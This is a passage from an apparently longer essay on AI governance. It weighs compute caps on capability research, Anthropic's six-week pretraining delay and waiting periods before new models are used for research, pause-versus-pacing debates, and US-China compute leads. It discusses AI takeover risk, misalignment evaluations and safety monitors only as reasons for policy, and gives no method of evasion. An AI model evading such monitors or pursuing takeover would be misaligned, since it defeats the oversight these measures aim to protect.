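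The case for taking safety chips from capability research gets stronger if the lab learns less from extra safety chips. In one of Gan's variations, where returns to safety compute are much weaker, the break-even point rises from 63.5% to 95%, the most that customers could get. Slowing capability research gives all safety work more time, including the half that needs no dedicated chips. A shortage of senior researchers is therefore a reason to slow capability research, even if the safety team can't use all the chips this frees.

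### A cap on capability research

Dean and Larsen would take far more from capability research than Gan's best plans do. They want to delay an *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, so each generation speeds up work on the next and progress becomes very fast. They estimate that limiting capability research to 15% of a lab's compute from January 2027 would delay the explosion by about a year.

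Gan's equation gives a similar answer. In Dean and Larsen's example of a lab today, capability work uses 66% of compute. Cutting this to 15% would multiply the pace by √(15/66), or 0.48, and an 18-month period would take about 27 months, a delay of nine months. The two estimates aren't independent, since Gan borrowed much of the scenario from the AI Futures Project, where Dean and Larsen published their plan. But they suggest that the one-year estimate doesn't depend on a peculiarity of one model.

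Most of the released chips would go to customers. In a version of the example with capability work at 20%, the lab has 46 percentage points of compute to reassign. Customers get 32 of them, misuse filters get 7, and R&D with minimal effect on capabilities gets the other 7. That R&D's share rises from 4% to 11%, so safety researchers would have nearly three times as much compute, which they could probably use more easily than Gan's sevenfold increase.

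The cap is less expensive than it sounds because the lab could serve customers with 51% of its compute instead of 19%, and Anthropic says demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply. The lab would earn more now but have weaker models later. Whether this is worthwhile depends mainly on whether its competitors accept the same cap and whether audits can verify that they have.

Tadepalli gives another reason to limit compute. METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. But when AI makes researchers more productive, their lab has a reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and that compute also speeds up progress. When Tadepalli counts the added compute separately, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. If this is right, restricting research compute would slow a lab considerably even if its staff could use AI as much as they liked.

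Dean and Larsen say they published quickly and aren't very confident in any particular detail. They also think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover. Its main use would be to arrange something more lasting, such as an international agreement.

### Six weeks or three days

Anthropic has chosen to loosen its time limit. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It first wants to protect the models' weights better and improve their alignment. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

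After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to improve future models. The company calls this waiting period an experiment and may lengthen it. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier lab wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first, and would let a government agency increase the period.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But according to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the AI Futures Project's model puts the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities at a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The group expects much more from the waiting periods:

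| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait, for every new model | full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| | automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, for every new model | full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
| | automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
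| 15% cap on capability compute | intelligence explosion | about a year |

All of these estimates come from one group, and the ranges around the medians are wide. The 60- to 90-day estimates also assume, generously, that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

The six-week delay has such a small effect because research continues in the meantime. Anthropic's researchers and their AI agents can still look for better training methods, and the January run can use whatever they find. The company mostly loses six weeks of help from the new model. If that model makes research 6% faster (an invented figure), getting it 42 days later sets research back by about 42 × 0.06 = 2.5 days.

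A waiting period can delay a distant milestone by more than its own length because it applies again to each model. With a 14-day wait, the second model arrives late because the first couldn't be used to develop it during that time, and the third arrives later still, so a distant milestone can slip by four weeks.

Both figures for the six-week delay can therefore be right, because they refer to different deadlines. A security team that has to protect the new weights before they exist gains the full six weeks, which is enough time for many of the improvements to test environments described earlier. But a theorist who needs a result before AI takes over AI research gains less than a working week.

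Some people doubt that Anthropic gave up even six weeks. A reader of StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on their later training anyway. Outsiders can't tell whether that is true. Another reader pointed to the staff Anthropic is moving to safety work, which would be a lot to give up for show. According to Constantin, they include several of its most senior capability leads. They already know how to choose questions and supervise others, but they will have to learn which questions matter in safety.

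ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. Investors didn't seem to think the delay would cost much.

### Slow down, or stop?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that labs must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because AI has great benefits, authoritarian states must not build it first, and labs can build it safely if they make the right choices. A practical advantage of a limited slowdown is that one company can start it alone and learn how a measure works before a law requires it.

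Lifland supports several of Amodei's proposals, including compulsory risk assessments and outside evaluators inside labs, but thinks they fall far short. In Lifland's view, making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States isn't nearly that far ahead of China, so it would probably need an agreement with China. Lifland would pause AI R&D as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed because China was determined to race, Lifland would have American labs resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

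The two positions differ mostly over how long alignment will take. American rules could provide much of the time needed if one or two more years of careful work would be enough, but no lead is long enough if it takes ten. Nobody has a good estimate. METR's reviews somewhat support Lifland's position, because evaluators who can't confidently rule out misalignment in today's models are probably more than a year away from showing that much more capable ones are safe.

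A pause has its own risk. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt progress and then resume in a worse position. Leicht prefers pacing, which lets governments speed up or slow down as conditions change, but complains that nobody knows what it means in practice. A pause is at least easy to define, and AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that a government could enforce one by requiring companies to use all their compute to run models rather than improve them.

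Amodei also proposes blocking models that reach certain capability levels unless safety has improved to match. Someone would have to judge whether it has, and the science of risk assessment is too weak to make such judgements uncontroversial. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) compares a compute cap with a rule that labs must use older models for research. The cap slows research immediately, while the rule has more effect in the long run. Ignoring politics, the post favours combining them. It rates the two as nearly equal and supports pushing for whichever is more feasible, though Lifland prefers the cap for now.

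Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the strategy behind Amodei's limited slowdown, which is to keep Anthropic at the frontier so that other labs copy its good practices. Amodei admits that being ahead also accelerates the field, and that a company can set an example without leading, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's practices are still badly inadequate, so the strategy speeds up the race while setting too low a standard. This objection is serious, and a six-week delay doesn't answer it.

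### Would rivals catch up?

The usual argument against any slowdown is that rivals won't slow down too, so a less careful developer could take the lead and the world may end up with more dangerous AI than if nobody had waited. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), written for Forethought, answers this by comparing compute. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack thinks the lab's advantage makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. Gan's square root gives almost the same number (√3.5 ≈ 1.87).

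This leaves considerable room to slow down. Suppose both labs now use 66% of their compute for capability research, and the American one accepts a 15% cap. Its research speed relative to the Chinese lab becomes

√(3.5 × 15/66) ≈ 0.89

Under the cap, the Chinese lab would gain a little over a month on the American lab in a year. Amodei puts the American lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, so a year under the cap would use up a modest part of that lead.

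Parrack adds that going fast doesn't always save time. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of those delays. The American lead is also worth little if China can steal the weights. Labs could use the extra time to prevent this, although Parrack thinks they would probably need help to keep out a government.

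Parrack acknowledges that the argument could fail if China pooled its chips while American companies kept theirs apart, or if export controls on chips stopped working. A country could also misjudge its lead and lose it. The compute comparison is a good reply to the claim that any slowdown would let China win, but it doesn't show that the United States could safely stop alone for years.

It also doesn't help one lab acting alone. Anthropic's closest competitors are American, and they have plenty of chips. If Anthropic's lead over the next lab is three months, delays that set it back six weeks use up half of that lead. That is a good reason for Amodei to want a law covering all of these labs.

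### What the same researchers could do with more time

Extending a deadline gives a team more researcher time and more compute. In the earlier six-month example, the team was one senior-month and five units of compute short of doing all four short projects, so its best plan was worth 30 points. Another half a month adds one senior-month from its two senior researchers and about eight units of compute. The team can then do all four projects, for 36 points, without hiring anyone or persuading two executives to approve different requests.

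If the deadline moves by only three days, the team gains a fifth of a senior-month, and the plan stays at 30. Whether Anthropic's delay helps a project therefore depends on which of the two deadlines applies to it. Even a full year would be too short for the example's most valuable project, which takes 24 months.

Time may also be worth more than compute to a team that can't add senior staff. If Tadepalli's formula holds for safety research, doubling a team's compute makes it 2^0.45 ≈ 1.37 times as fast, so it does about 16.4 months' work in a year. With its old compute, the team would need 4.4 more months to do the same work. Only the extra months would help with theory.

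Waiting periods help most with work that can start only when a new model exists. Using the earlier lead times, a team could finish roughly the following before the model begins to help with capability research:

| Waiting period | Work that could finish |
|---|---|
| 14 days | most runs of existing tests |
| 60 days | also an outside review of a risk report, an incident investigation and usually a safer test environment |
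| 90 days | also an outside study with deep access and usually a new monitor |

Much of this work would need the same senior people, so a team couldn't do everything on the list at once. A monitor that takes 90 days to build might also come too late for some risks, because the lab could still use the model for other work during the wait.

A slower rate of new models would save time in another way. In the earlier example, a team with an 18-month project repeated its main experiment on seven new models, which took 14 weeks. If new models came out every five months instead of every two and a half, the team would repeat it only three times and save eight weeks. But it would also wait longer for AI assistants that are better at research. This delay matters less for the work that most needs senior researchers, since agents are still poor at it.

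A delay of six weeks, 90 days or even a year would leave the number of senior researchers almost unchanged. If development slowed for as long as Lifland wants, many of today's junior researchers would have time to become senior, so the limit on senior researchers, which money can hardly change, would begin to loosen too.
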